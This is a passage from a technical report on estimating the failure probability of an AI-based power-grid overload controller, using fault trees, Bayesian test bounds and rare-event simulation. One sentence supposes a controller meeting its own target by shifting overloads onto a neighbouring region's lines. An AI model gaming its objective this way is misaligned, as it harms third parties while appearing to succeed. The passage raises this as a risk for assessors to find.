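      +-- AND --+-- channel A fails from a cause of its own
      |         |
      |         +-- channel B fails from a cause of its own
      |
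      +-- a shared cause makes both channels fail
```

The last branch stands for all the basic events in the table that apply. Some are momentary, like a bad forecast, while others persist. Suppose a faulty version reaches both channels once in ten years and runs for four days before someone removes it. If overloads are spread evenly over the year, the chance that it is running during any given overload is 0.1 × 4/365, or about 0.0011. If it fails on every overload, this event alone would exceed the controller's whole allowance of 1 in 1,000.

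### INL's method for redundant digital systems

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has turned this kind of search into a fixed procedure for nuclear plants. Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, call it redundancy-guided systems-theoretic hazard analysis, or RESHA. It has seven steps:

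1. Sketch the hardware and the flow of information.
2. Build a fault tree of hardware failures.
3. Use STPA to find the unsafe control actions at each level of redundancy.
4. Add them to the tree as basic events.
5. Mark those that appear in more than one channel as possible common-cause failures.
6. Solve the tree for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that bring about the unwanted event.
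7. Look for what could trigger the worst of them, and remove it.

A cut set with only one member is a single point of failure. In the small tree above, the broken link and the shared cause are both single points of failure, even though the system has two controllers.

RESHA also adds a category that STPA lacks, the "unsafe information flow", which comes from a component that processes data but has no authority to act. Bao and colleagues give the example of an automatic light that stays on at midday because a processor has the wrong time zone. The light's controller works correctly, so repairing it would not help. A close equivalent in grid control rooms is the state estimator, a program that corrects raw measurements and fills in missing ones. It should have its own basic event, which will often appear under both channels and under the staff.

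Using a more detailed tree can change the risk estimate. Bao and colleagues replaced a conservative overall figure for common-cause failure with a tree for a safety system that has four redundant divisions, and the estimated frequency of core damage from medium-sized coolant leaks fell by 21%. They present this as a demonstration based on very limited design information and test data, so the 21% figure does not describe a real plant.

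The method does not determine how similar two channels must be before a shared failure becomes likely, a question Bao and colleagues put outside their scope. They also have two techniques for estimating software failure probabilities, one based on defects found in testing and the other on the quality of the development process. They say neither can predict how, when or how often an AI system will fail, because its behaviour depends on data as well as source code. The grid operator can therefore use RESHA to decide where to put the basic events, but not to estimate their probabilities.

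When the probability of a software common-cause failure is unknown, analysts can set it to 1 and recalculate the plant's risk. Bao and colleagues describe industry guidance that takes this approach. If the risk is still tolerable, the analysts don't need a better estimate. In the grid example, the calculation would give 100 × 1 × 0.1 = 10 outages a year, a thousand times the tolerable rate. The controller's reliability therefore matters, but a different method is needed to determine whether it is good enough.

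### A framework for general-purpose AI

Wisakanto and colleagues wrote their framework for systems such as large language models, whose possible uses nobody can fully list. It starts with four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings let it reach, and where harm could occur. For each category, assessors trace paths forward from a property of the system to a harm, and backward from a harm to the properties that would make it possible.

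Much of this is unnecessary for a controller with one job. The most useful part is the distinction between harm a controller causes by doing its job badly and harm it causes by doing its job well. FMEA and the five causes above mostly concern the first kind. A controller could cause the second kind by pushing every overload across the border onto a neighbouring region's lines, which would let it meet its own target every time.

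The assessors then assign each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The highest likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and each step down the scale lowers the odds by at least a factor of ten. Such bands suit questions with almost no data, but they are too coarse for the grid controller, where a factor of ten separates an acceptable failure probability from one that exceeds the target.

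The framework can also understate the combined risk of several scenarios. For each group of related properties, it reports the highest risk level so that averaging cannot hide a serious scenario, but this doesn't account for frequencies adding up. Ten scenarios that each cause an outage once in 1,000 years together cause one every 100 years, which is the grid operator's entire tolerance, while the highest individual frequency is still once in 1,000 years. The framework separately counts the scenarios at each level, though only in bands.

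*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls the approach robust and defensible. Wisakanto and colleagues describe it more modestly, as a set of incremental improvements that depends heavily on expert judgement. They leave correlated failures across several AI systems to future research, although the probability of such failures is the most important quantity for two redundant controllers.

### The scenarios nobody listed

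A failure scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the estimated risk, as with floods in the Fukushima operator's analysis. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell describes quantitative analysis as resting on a complete set of known failure scenarios, grouped into classes. A class such as "both controllers misjudge the same overload" covers many cases that nobody has imagined individually.

No method can certify that the list of failure paths is complete. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that theirs cannot. *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems* (Morozov, Fabarisov and Vock, 2026) reviews 95 papers and finds it unclear whether existing methods can capture the complex failures of AI-driven plants. An assessor can still look for signs that something is missing.

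One way to check the list of scenarios is to try to match every recorded incident and failed test to one of them. If 10 of 50 test failures match nothing, the list is incomplete, and the assessor can add a basic event called "unexplained wrong command" and give it a fifth of the controller's failure probability. Until someone explains those failures, it is prudent to assume that they would affect both channels.

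Another check is to have two teams search separately, then compare their lists to estimate how many scenarios both missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. If one team finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50. The teams have found 35 between them, so about 15 are missing. This assumes that the teams search independently. If they attended the same courses and read the same incident reports, they will tend to find and miss the same scenarios, and the true number missing will be higher than the estimate.

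Testing can make up for some omissions from the fault tree. If test engineers draw overloads from the real operational profile, they will also count failures whose causes nobody listed. Testing doesn't help when it leaves out the same cause as the fault tree. For example, if both the fault tree and the simulator leave out generator delays, a controller trained and tested in that simulator will never encounter them, and the measured failure probability will exclude the failures they cause.

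## Estimating failure probability from tests and operating records

The fault tree contains events such as "the model gives a wrong command in this situation", and each needs a probability. The most direct way to estimate the failure probability of the whole controller is to test it on many overloads and count its failures. This takes a long time when failures are rare. A controller that fails on average once in 50 overloads, 20 times the target rate of 1 in 1,000, still has a 13% chance of getting through 100 overloads without a failure.

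### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. Suppose that p stays the same from one demand to the next, and that the outcome of one demand has no bearing on the others. The controller then handles a single demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean demands, the assessor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a small probability, 1 − C, where C is the chosen confidence level:

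(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of clean demands needed to support a claim:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C = 0.95 and p = 0.001, n is 2,995. With p = 0.0001, it is about 30,000. For small p, n is close to 3/p at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The grid controller meets 100 overloads a year, so showing that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 would take about 30 years of service without a failure, and showing 1 in 10,000 would take about 300.

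The 95% means that a controller that fails once in 1,000 demands or more often has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a controller that passed is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a good controller was before the test.

Good controllers can also fail the test. A controller that averages one failure in 3,000 demands is three times better than required, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure. For a controller that averages one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%. If the controller fails once during the test, supporting the same claim takes about 4,740 demands in total, and after two failures it takes about 6,300. The assessor should fix the length of the test beforehand, because extending it until the results look good gives a bad controller extra chances to pass.

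### The argument over quantifying software reliability

Some industries need tests far longer than thirty years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft systems that are allowed a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure of such a system is about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

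Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to shorten testing. Reliability growth models fit a trend to the failures that occur while engineers find and remove bugs, then extrapolate it. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other method runs several separately written versions of a program and has them vote. This gives a very low estimated failure probability if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli showed that confirming the independence takes about as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

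Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30 years without a failure, the chance of another 30 without one is therefore one half. An observer can give a system even odds of running for a billion hours without failure only after watching it run that long without one.

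A developer's good record is limited evidence that its next product will meet its target. If all n of its previous products met their targets, and the observer again began with no opinion, the expected probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the new product still has a one in ten chance of missing its target. Debugging brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

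The grid controller's target is much easier than these. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in 10 million hours, and the controller is allowed to fail about once in 90,000 hours. They concede that engineers can quantify even extreme reliability if a system rarely receives inputs and each test is quick. If each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but one receiving one input a month would need 16 days. They caution that slow systems usually need more computing time per input, and that judging whether an answer is correct can take longer than producing it. The grid controller handles only one overload every three or four days, so it should be relatively quick to test, provided that the assessor can trust simulated demands.

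In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had interpreted it as setting a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. They added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that judges each outcome right or wrong.

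Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the statistical approach more broadly. They argue that the assumption of a constant failure probability p is unwarranted for most software. In one of their examples, a program's counter overflows after 65,535 correct executions, so the program is certain to fail on the next one. In another, a program mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure and then failed on 29 February 2020.

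Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the calendar example a textbook mistake because the tester never sampled the dates on which the program would have to work. They find the assumptions reasonable for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands. Their best evidence is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose main software-based protection system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence by statistical testing. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that the examples are supposed to refute the Bernoulli model but never met its conditions, which are independent trials and a constant probability of failure.

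The defenders have the stronger argument for targets near 1 in 1,000, and Sizewell B's target is the same as the grid controller's. But the grid controller fits the assumptions less well than a reactor protection system does, because overloads come in clusters, during a heatwave for example. A frozen model that treats each overload afresh has no counter that could overflow, but it may make the same mistake throughout a cluster.

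### What the assessor believed beforehand

Bayesian statistics lets the assessor state the probability that p is below the target. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each value of p is before the test. The assessor then multiplies the prior by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of n demands without a failure, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. This gives the posterior, which expresses how plausible each value is after the test.

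Analysts often use a beta prior, Beta(a, b), because it is easy to update. After n clean demands, it becomes Beta(a, b + n). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a common default. After 3,000 clean demands it becomes Beta(0.5, 3000.5), which puts 95% of the probability below 6.4 in 10,000. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible and gives a 95% bound of 10 in 10,000 after the same demands. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but the Jeffreys bound is more than a third lower.

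Informative priors matter much more. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use three beta priors to represent three assessors, all of whom expect p to be 1 in 10,000 on average. The table applies them to the grid controller:

| Prior | 95% upper bound before testing | After 3,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
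| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.0010 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.99 | 0.00064 |
| Beta(0.1, 1000) | 0.00058 | 0.00014 |
| Beta(1, 10000) | 0.00030 | 0.00023 |
| Beta(2, 20000) | 0.00024 | 0.00021 |

All three informative priors put the bound below the target of 0.001 before the controller has faced any overloads. For the assessor in the last row, a test equivalent to 30 years of service barely changes the bound. A vendor who presents only the right-hand column could make a prior opinion look like a test result, so a reviewer should always ask for the middle column too.

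### The worst prior the assessor can defend

Few assessors can justify a full prior distribution for the failure probability p. An assessor might defend the statement "I am 70% confident that p is no more than 1 in 10,000" but be unable to say how the 70% is spread over the values below that figure, or the other 30% over those above it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the partial statement. Its result is the one given by the least favourable of all the priors that agree with that statement.

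For a clean test, the least favourable prior is easy to find. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that p is at most ε, and let b be the target. Within the good range, the value least likely to produce a clean run is ε itself, so the whole of θ goes there. Among the values that miss the target, those just above b are the most likely to produce a clean run, so the rest goes there. After n clean demands, the assessor's confidence that p meets the target is at least

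θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the grid controller, ε is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1 in 1,000:

| Confidence beforehand that p ≤ 1 in 10,000 | Worst-case confidence in the target after 3,000 clean demands | Clean demands needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | 2,330 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 62% | 5,710 |
| 1% | 13% | 8,370 |

An assessor who has a good case beforehand loses little by being cautious, but that case is hard to make for a learned controller. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list the usual evidence: successful operation elsewhere, parts of the program that engineers have analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process. Engineers can analyse little of a neural network line by line, and service in another region involves a different mix of overloads.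 A grid operator that claimed 70% for a vendor's first product would struggle to defend the figure.

Salako and Muhammad also show how much more testing a cautious assessor can need when starting with very little evidence. If the grid operator wants a 90% probability that the controller will handle its next 500 demands, about five years' worth, without failure, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough under the uniform prior. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of p, and look for the worst prior that matches those probabilities. The requirement rises to between about 41,000 and 49,000 demands, depending on where they draw the boundary between the upper two ranges. The roughly tenfold increase is partly due to the uniform prior, which gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that p is below 1 in 10,000. The increase would be smaller for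 an assessor with real evidence.

The choice of prior matters even more if the controller fails during the test. If the assessor divides the possible values of p into only two ranges, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, and later successes cannot raise it. To avoid this, the assessor needs at least three ranges and evidence that the controller is very reliable but not perfect.

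After a failure, engineers will want to correct the fault and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the correction had no effect. In their example, one failure raises the number of demands required under the uniform prior from 4,602 to 9,450. Even this assumption may be too optimistic for a learned controller, because retraining can make the controller worse. The assessor therefore has to decide separately how much of the earlier evidence still applies after an update.

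### Matching the tests to the operational profile

All these calculations assume that the tests follow the operational profile, the mix of situations the controller meets in service. For a control program, one test is a whole episode, during which measurements change over time. In the grid example, an episode runs from when the line exceeds its rating until the controller succeeds or fails.

Test engineers often depart from the profile deliberately, because they learn more from difficult cases. Suppose they run 1,000 tests in each of three kinds of situation:

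| Situation | Share of overloads in service | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other lines in service | 90% | 1,000 | 0 |
| One other line out of service | 9% | 1,000 | 2 |
| Storm, with several lines out | 1% | 1,000 | 20 |

The controller failed 22 of 3,000 tests, or 0.73%, but that figure describes a grid where a third of all overloads happen in storms. To estimate p for the real grid, the assessor weights the failure fraction in each situation by how common the situation is in service:

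p ≈ (0.90 × 0) + (0.09 × 0.002) + (0.01 × 0.020) = 0.00038

This estimate is well within the target, but the tests don't yet support it. A thousand tests without a failure, all with the other lines in service, give a 95% upper bound of 0.003 on the failure probability in that situation. Since that situation accounts for 90% of overloads, it could contribute as much as 0.0027 to p, almost three times the whole target. Reweighting corrects the mix of situations, but it can't make up for the engineers running too few tests of the common, easy ones.

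Engineers cannot use test results to estimate how often the controller fails in a situation they did not test. If storms cause 1% of overloads and the engineers ran no storm tests, the controller might fail in every overload caused by a storm, which would add 0.01 to p, the probability of failure per overload. The assessor should include that 0.01 until someone tests the controller under storm conditions.

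The shares are also estimates. Ten years of records contain about 1,000 overloads, so a 1% share for storms is based on about ten events, and the true share could easily be between 0.5% and 1.8%. At 1.8%, the estimate of p rises from 0.00038 to 0.00054. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program under one profile and predict its reliability under another. Reweighting only partly solves that problem, because it assumes the controller's failure rate within each category is the same in both places.

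### Tests that resemble one another

A water-treatment model that runs every minute makes 3,000 decisions in about two days. Two days of correct dosing would convince few people that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, because the water hardly changes from one minute to the next and the decisions are closer to a handful of tests, each repeated many times.

The same problem can affect the grid controller's tests. Suppose the engineers take records from 60 weeks and build 50 overload episodes from each, changing which line overloads and by how much. This gives them 3,000 episodes, but the 50 from one week share the same weather and lines out for maintenance, and have similar demand. Let the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same week be 0.2. When failures are rare, this means that if one episode fails, any other from that week has roughly a 20% chance of failing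 too.

Survey statisticians correct for such clustering with the design effect, the factor by which correlation reduces the value of a sample. For m tests in each cluster with correlation ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + (49 × 0.2) = 10.8

The 3,000 episodes are therefore worth about 3,000 / 10.8, or 280 independent ones. If all of them are clean, they support a claim of about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 1,000. The engineers need episodes from more weeks, because even an unlimited number built from the same 60 weeks would be worth at most 60 / 0.2 = 300 independent tests.

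The design effect is only an approximation here because it measures the loss of precision in an average. A zero-failure bound depends on how failures cluster within a week, which a single correlation does not determine. Under the beta-binomial model, in which each week has its own failure probability drawn from a beta distribution, the same failure-free tests provide as much evidence as about 650 independent ones, still less than a quarter of the number the target requires.

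A test with no failures cannot reveal this correlation, because the assessor estimates it from whether failures cluster in certain weeks. A very reliable controller would be expected to produce a clean record, but an unreliable one would usually produce one too if its failures all fell in a few weeks that the engineers happened not to pick. The assessor has to estimate the correlation from other evidence, such as the failures of earlier versions or how far below its rating the controller brought each line. If those margins are similar within a week but differ between weeks, the failures probably cluster by week too.

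### When clean tests lower confidence

An assessor who suspects that test outcomes are correlated but cannot measure the correlation can include that suspicion in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) does this by modelling the tests as a Markov chain, in which each outcome may depend on the one before. The model has two unknowns, p, the probability that a test fails, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if λ equals p, and failures and successes come in runs if λ is larger. If λ = 1, every test repeats the first outcome, so a controller with a p of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests.

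The assessor states a confidence θ that p is at most ε, as before, and now also a probability φ that the tests are positively correlated. Conservative Bayesian inference again looks for the least favourable prior, which assigns all of φ to a controller just above the target with λ = 1. If the assessor rules out negative correlation, which has little effect on the result anyway, the worst-case confidence becomes

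θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]

The last term is new, and it does not shrink as n grows. Suppose θ is 70% for the grid controller, with the same ε and b as before, and the assessor gives correlation a probability of 5%. After 3,000 clean demands, the worst-case confidence is 89%, compared with 97% without that doubt. No number of clean tests can raise it to 95%, because it peaks just below 90% at about 3,800 demands, then falls to 84% at 10,000 and 41% at 30,000.

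Even a controller that fails only once in 10,000 demands should fail about three times in 30,000. If it has not failed at all, the assessor has reason to suspect the test, because the engineers may have kept generating easy overloads or the oracle may be missing failures. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall in confidence in their example. Their assessor starts out 75% confident that p is at most 1 in 100,000 and needs to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

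They also identify a case in which failure-free tests cannot undermine confidence. This happens when the assessor assigns a probability θ to the system having no faults at all, because a fault-free system could account for any number of successes. With θ at 70% and φ at 5%, the worst-case confidence for the grid target would keep rising towards 93%. Some reactor protection systems may be simple enough to justify such a belief. Salako and Zhao don't apply it to self-driving cars because the cars depend on imperfect machine learning, and the same objection applies to the grid controller.

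A few failures in a test can eventually help an assessor gain confidence in a controller, because a mix of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation between outcomes. Confidence can then approach certainty, although this may take a very large number of further successes. However, if the failures are isolated and the assessor's prior belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as the belief that the controller is very reliable, the worst-case confidence stays at zero however long the test continues.

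These results are worst cases, so a fall in an assessor's confidence doesn't show that the controller has become less reliable. To look for evidence against the unfavourable explanations, engineers can run a controller with known faults through the same test to see whether the oracle catches them, and they can draw episodes from more weeks. Either step may justify a smaller φ, which would improve the result more than another 10,000 episodes of the same kind.

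### What records of conventional digital control contain

Operating records avoid some of these problems, because real demands come from the real profile. No grid operator has published a long record for a learned controller like the one in the example. The nearest substitute is the experience of nuclear plants with conventional digital control, which Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, reviewed for INL and the US nuclear regulator. They used two databases:

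| | Reports to the regulator, 2016–2023 | Industry database, 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Events screened | 1,580 | 2,104 |
| Related to digital control | 43 | 636 (potentially) |
| Involving hardware | 23 | 489 |
| Involving software | 20 | 178 |

In the industry database, 31 events involved both hardware and software and appear in both rows.

Software accounts for 47% of the digital events reported to the regulator and 28% of those in the industry database. Much of the difference probably comes from what each source collects. Plants must report safety-significant events to the regulator, while the industry database also includes routine equipment trouble, and more than half of its digital events involved radiation monitors or plant computers. Both shares are too large for a PRA to model only hardware failures. The 43 digital events reported to the regulator included 19 unexpected reactor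 shutdowns, about 5.6% of all such shutdowns in the period.

Liu and colleagues cite an earlier Brookhaven National Laboratory study of reports from 2005 to 2015. The study found 97 relevant digital events, of which 18 were confirmed or potential common-cause failures. That fraction, 19%, is not a reliable estimate of the beta factor, because some of the 18 were only potential and plants are more likely to report a failure that affects several channels than one that affects a single channel. It still suggests that shared causes are too common to leave out.

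Liu and colleagues also distinguish the usual common-cause failure of redundant channels from a single digital failure that affects several different plant functions or misleads the operators. Analysts tend to combine the two, but Liu and colleagues recommend modelling the second explicitly in the PRA. In the grid example, a faulty state estimator that misleads both the controller and the control-room staff is a failure of the second kind.

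These counts can't be converted into failure probabilities because the databases do not consistently record how many devices were in use, how long they ran or how many demands they met. Twenty software failures would mean a probability of 1 in 1,000 if there were 20,000 demands, but 1 in 100,000 if there were 2 million. Causes are often missing too. The industry database gives no known cause for 88.5% of its hardware events and 61.2% of its software events. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data help analysts decide which failures to include in a PRA but are not yet good enough for routine estimates of how often digital components fail.

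The grid operator can avoid this gap by recording every overload from the first day, including those the controller handled correctly, along with the model version, the inputs and the outcome. Five years without a failure would provide only 500 demands. Even if these were independent, they would support a claimed failure probability no lower than about 1 in 170 per demand.

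## Estimating rare failures by simulation

A simulator can produce as many overloads in minutes as the grid operator sees in five years. Engineers can run the controller in simulation until it has failed many times, then calculate its failure rate. But measuring the rate of rare failures takes very many runs, and the measured rate applies to the simulated grid, which may differ from the real one.

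### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, engineers draw overloads at random from the operational profile, run the controller on each one, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. With n runs and a true failure probability p, the relative standard error (the typical error as a fraction of p) is about

1 / √(np)

If each of n runs fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is np. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. That is 100,000 runs if p is 1 in 1,000 and a million if p is 1 in 10,000. The zero-failure bound needs far fewer runs but gives only an upper limit on p.

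If each run takes a minute, a million runs would occupy one processor for almost two years, or a thousand processors for 17 hours. If that much computing time is available, plain Monte Carlo is the best choice because it has the fewest ways to go wrong. It becomes impractical for rarer events, such as two different controllers failing together once in a million overloads. Estimating that rate to within 10% would take 100 million runs, or 69 days on the same thousand processors.

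### Importance sampling

Importance sampling saves runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting for the excess. It has four steps:

1. Choose a proposal distribution H, which produces dangerous overloads more often than the operational profile Q does.
2. Draw n overloads from H and run the controller on each.
3. Give each overload x on which the controller fails the weight w(x) = Q(x) / H(x).
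4. Add up these weights and divide by n.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals p on average. An overload x turns up with probability H(x) and, if the controller fails on it, contributes Q(x)/H(x). Multiplying the two cancels H and leaves Q(x), and the sum of Q(x) over all failures is p. The cancellation works only if H can produce every failure that Q can.

The earlier reweighting of the grid controller's tests was a simple case of this method. Because the engineers ran a third of their tests in each situation, each weight is the situation's share in service divided by one third: 2.7 with all other lines in service, 0.27 with one other line out, and 0.03 in storms. These weights give the same estimate as before:

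(0 × 2.7 + 2 × 0.27 + 20 × 0.03) / 3,000 = 0.00038

The estimate's relative standard error is about 35%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 21,000 runs to match that. However, a single failure with all other lines in service would have raised the estimate to 0.00128, above the target of 0.001. The standard error does not reflect this possibility because engineers calculate it only from the failures they have seen.

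The ideal proposal distribution would sample only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in service. Engineers would need to know every failure to construct it, so they approximate it in stages. In the cross-entropy method, they simulate a batch of runs, keep the most dangerous ones, fit a new proposal to those, and repeat. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) applies this method to line overloads after grid faults, though without a learned controller.

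Long episodes make a good proposal harder to find, because the weights of the time steps multiply. If a proposal makes each of 20 disturbances 1.5 times as likely as in service, an episode containing all of them has a weight of about 1/3,300. A few episodes with much larger weights can then dominate the estimate.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

A proposal distribution that leaves out one kind of failure can produce a wrong estimate that looks precise. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compares estimation methods on a simulated pendulum that falls about twice in 100,000 runs, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial, and the trial was repeated ten times. Plain Monte Carlo would produce about one failure per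 trial on average, so its estimates varied widely. A version of the cross-entropy method learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average but varied by only about 5% of the true value, so repeating the trial would not have exposed the error.

Delecki and colleagues' own method adapts the disturbances to the system's current state. Its average error was 6% or less for the pendulum and three other systems: a car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and a fighter jet that must pull up before it hits the ground. The reference value for the pendulum came from 10 million plain runs, which would contain only about 200 failures, so it is uncertain by about 7%. At least three of the four controllers follow handwritten rules, but the method needs only a system's inputs and outputs, so engineers could try it on a learned controller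 too.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns of the same undetected underestimate in black-box systems generally. Engineers can guard against it with a defensive mixture, drawing a fixed share of the runs from the operational profile. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. The mixture may still take a long time to find a failure that the rest of the proposal misses, but the estimate remains unbiased and a single unexpected failure cannot dominate it. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, instead mix in a distribution that produces more extreme situations and reduce its share as the search proceeds.

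Engineers can also estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), a neural network learns a region intended to contain all the failures, and the method bounds the probability of landing in that region. A poor network should make the region too large and the bound too high, which is safer than underestimating the risk.

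A third option, using a control variate, doesn't need a proposal distribution. A control variate is a quantity that is quick to compute and tends to rise and fall with the one being estimated. Engineers could train a classifier to predict which overloads the controller will fail on, apply it to millions of overloads without simulating them, and correct its average error with a smaller number of full simulations. A bad classifier wastes simulation runs, but, as *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) points out, the estimate is unbiased however bad the classifier is.

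### Certifying a safe set of starting conditions

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (April 2026), Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues derive a guaranteed bound from a defensive mixture. They start with a set of initial conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe. A statistical model then searches this set in a more accurate simulator, concentrating on the border between success and failure, and the researchers draw a boundary around the failures it finds. Finally, they sample partly from inside that boundary and partly from the original distribution. DNV, an assurance company that had a researcher on the team, summarises the steps as find, target and certify in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

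With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where Z is the weighted estimate, V the variance of the weighted outcomes, W the largest possible weight and N the number of runs.

In one test, a car had to brake behind another. The true failure probability was 0.00845, and the new bound approached it much faster than the usual binomial bound from plain sampling. In the other test, a small drone had to stay between two heights. After a million runs, the new bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, against a true value of about 0.0137. The gain was smaller than in the car test, and the boundary missed some of the drone's failures.

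Both systems fail about once in 100 runs, and neither has a learned controller. The bound also requires more runs when failures are rarer. If the grid operator drew half its runs from the operational profile and wanted 95% confidence, the last term alone would be about 17/N. The operator would need about 17,200 runs to show that p is below 1 in 1,000, even if the controller never failed, compared with 2,995 for plain sampling. The method suits a controller that fails often enough for engineers to find where it fails.

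In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues address a different source of randomness. They study AI agents that choose their actions partly at random, and alter a copy of the agent's weights so that the copy takes the rare action more often. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent reference probabilities. The technique would not help with the grid controller, because its actions are not random.

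### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. Engineers first need a score for how close each episode came to failure. For the grid controller, this could be the highest loading on any line at the controller's deadline for relieving the overload. For simplicity, we assume that every failure shows up as a loading above 100% of the line's rating.

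| Level | Episodes that reach it | Share of the previous level | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loading above 82% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Loading above 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Loading above 96% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | Loading above 100%, a failure | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The engineers run 1,000 random overloads and keep the worst 100. The mildest of these has a loading of 82%, which becomes the first threshold. They then make small changes to the 100 overloads, such as a little more wind or demand, and run the controller again. They keep a changed overload only if its loading is still above 82%, and they accept or reject changes in a way that preserves the proportions of the operational profile. Once they have 1,000 overloads above 82%, they keep the worst 100 and repeat the process. Each level has a probability of 0.1, so four levels multiply to 1 in 10,000.

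In practice the last share will not be exactly 0.1, so the engineers use the share they observe. Shares other than 0.1 also work; *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for each level.

The four levels take about 4,000 runs in total, compared with a million for plain Monte Carlo, but their estimate is less accurate. Even if the episodes were independent, each level would have a relative standard error of about 9.5%, and the four together about 19%. Reducing this to 10% would take about 14,400 runs. The real error is larger, because episodes that descend from the same few overloads resemble one another.

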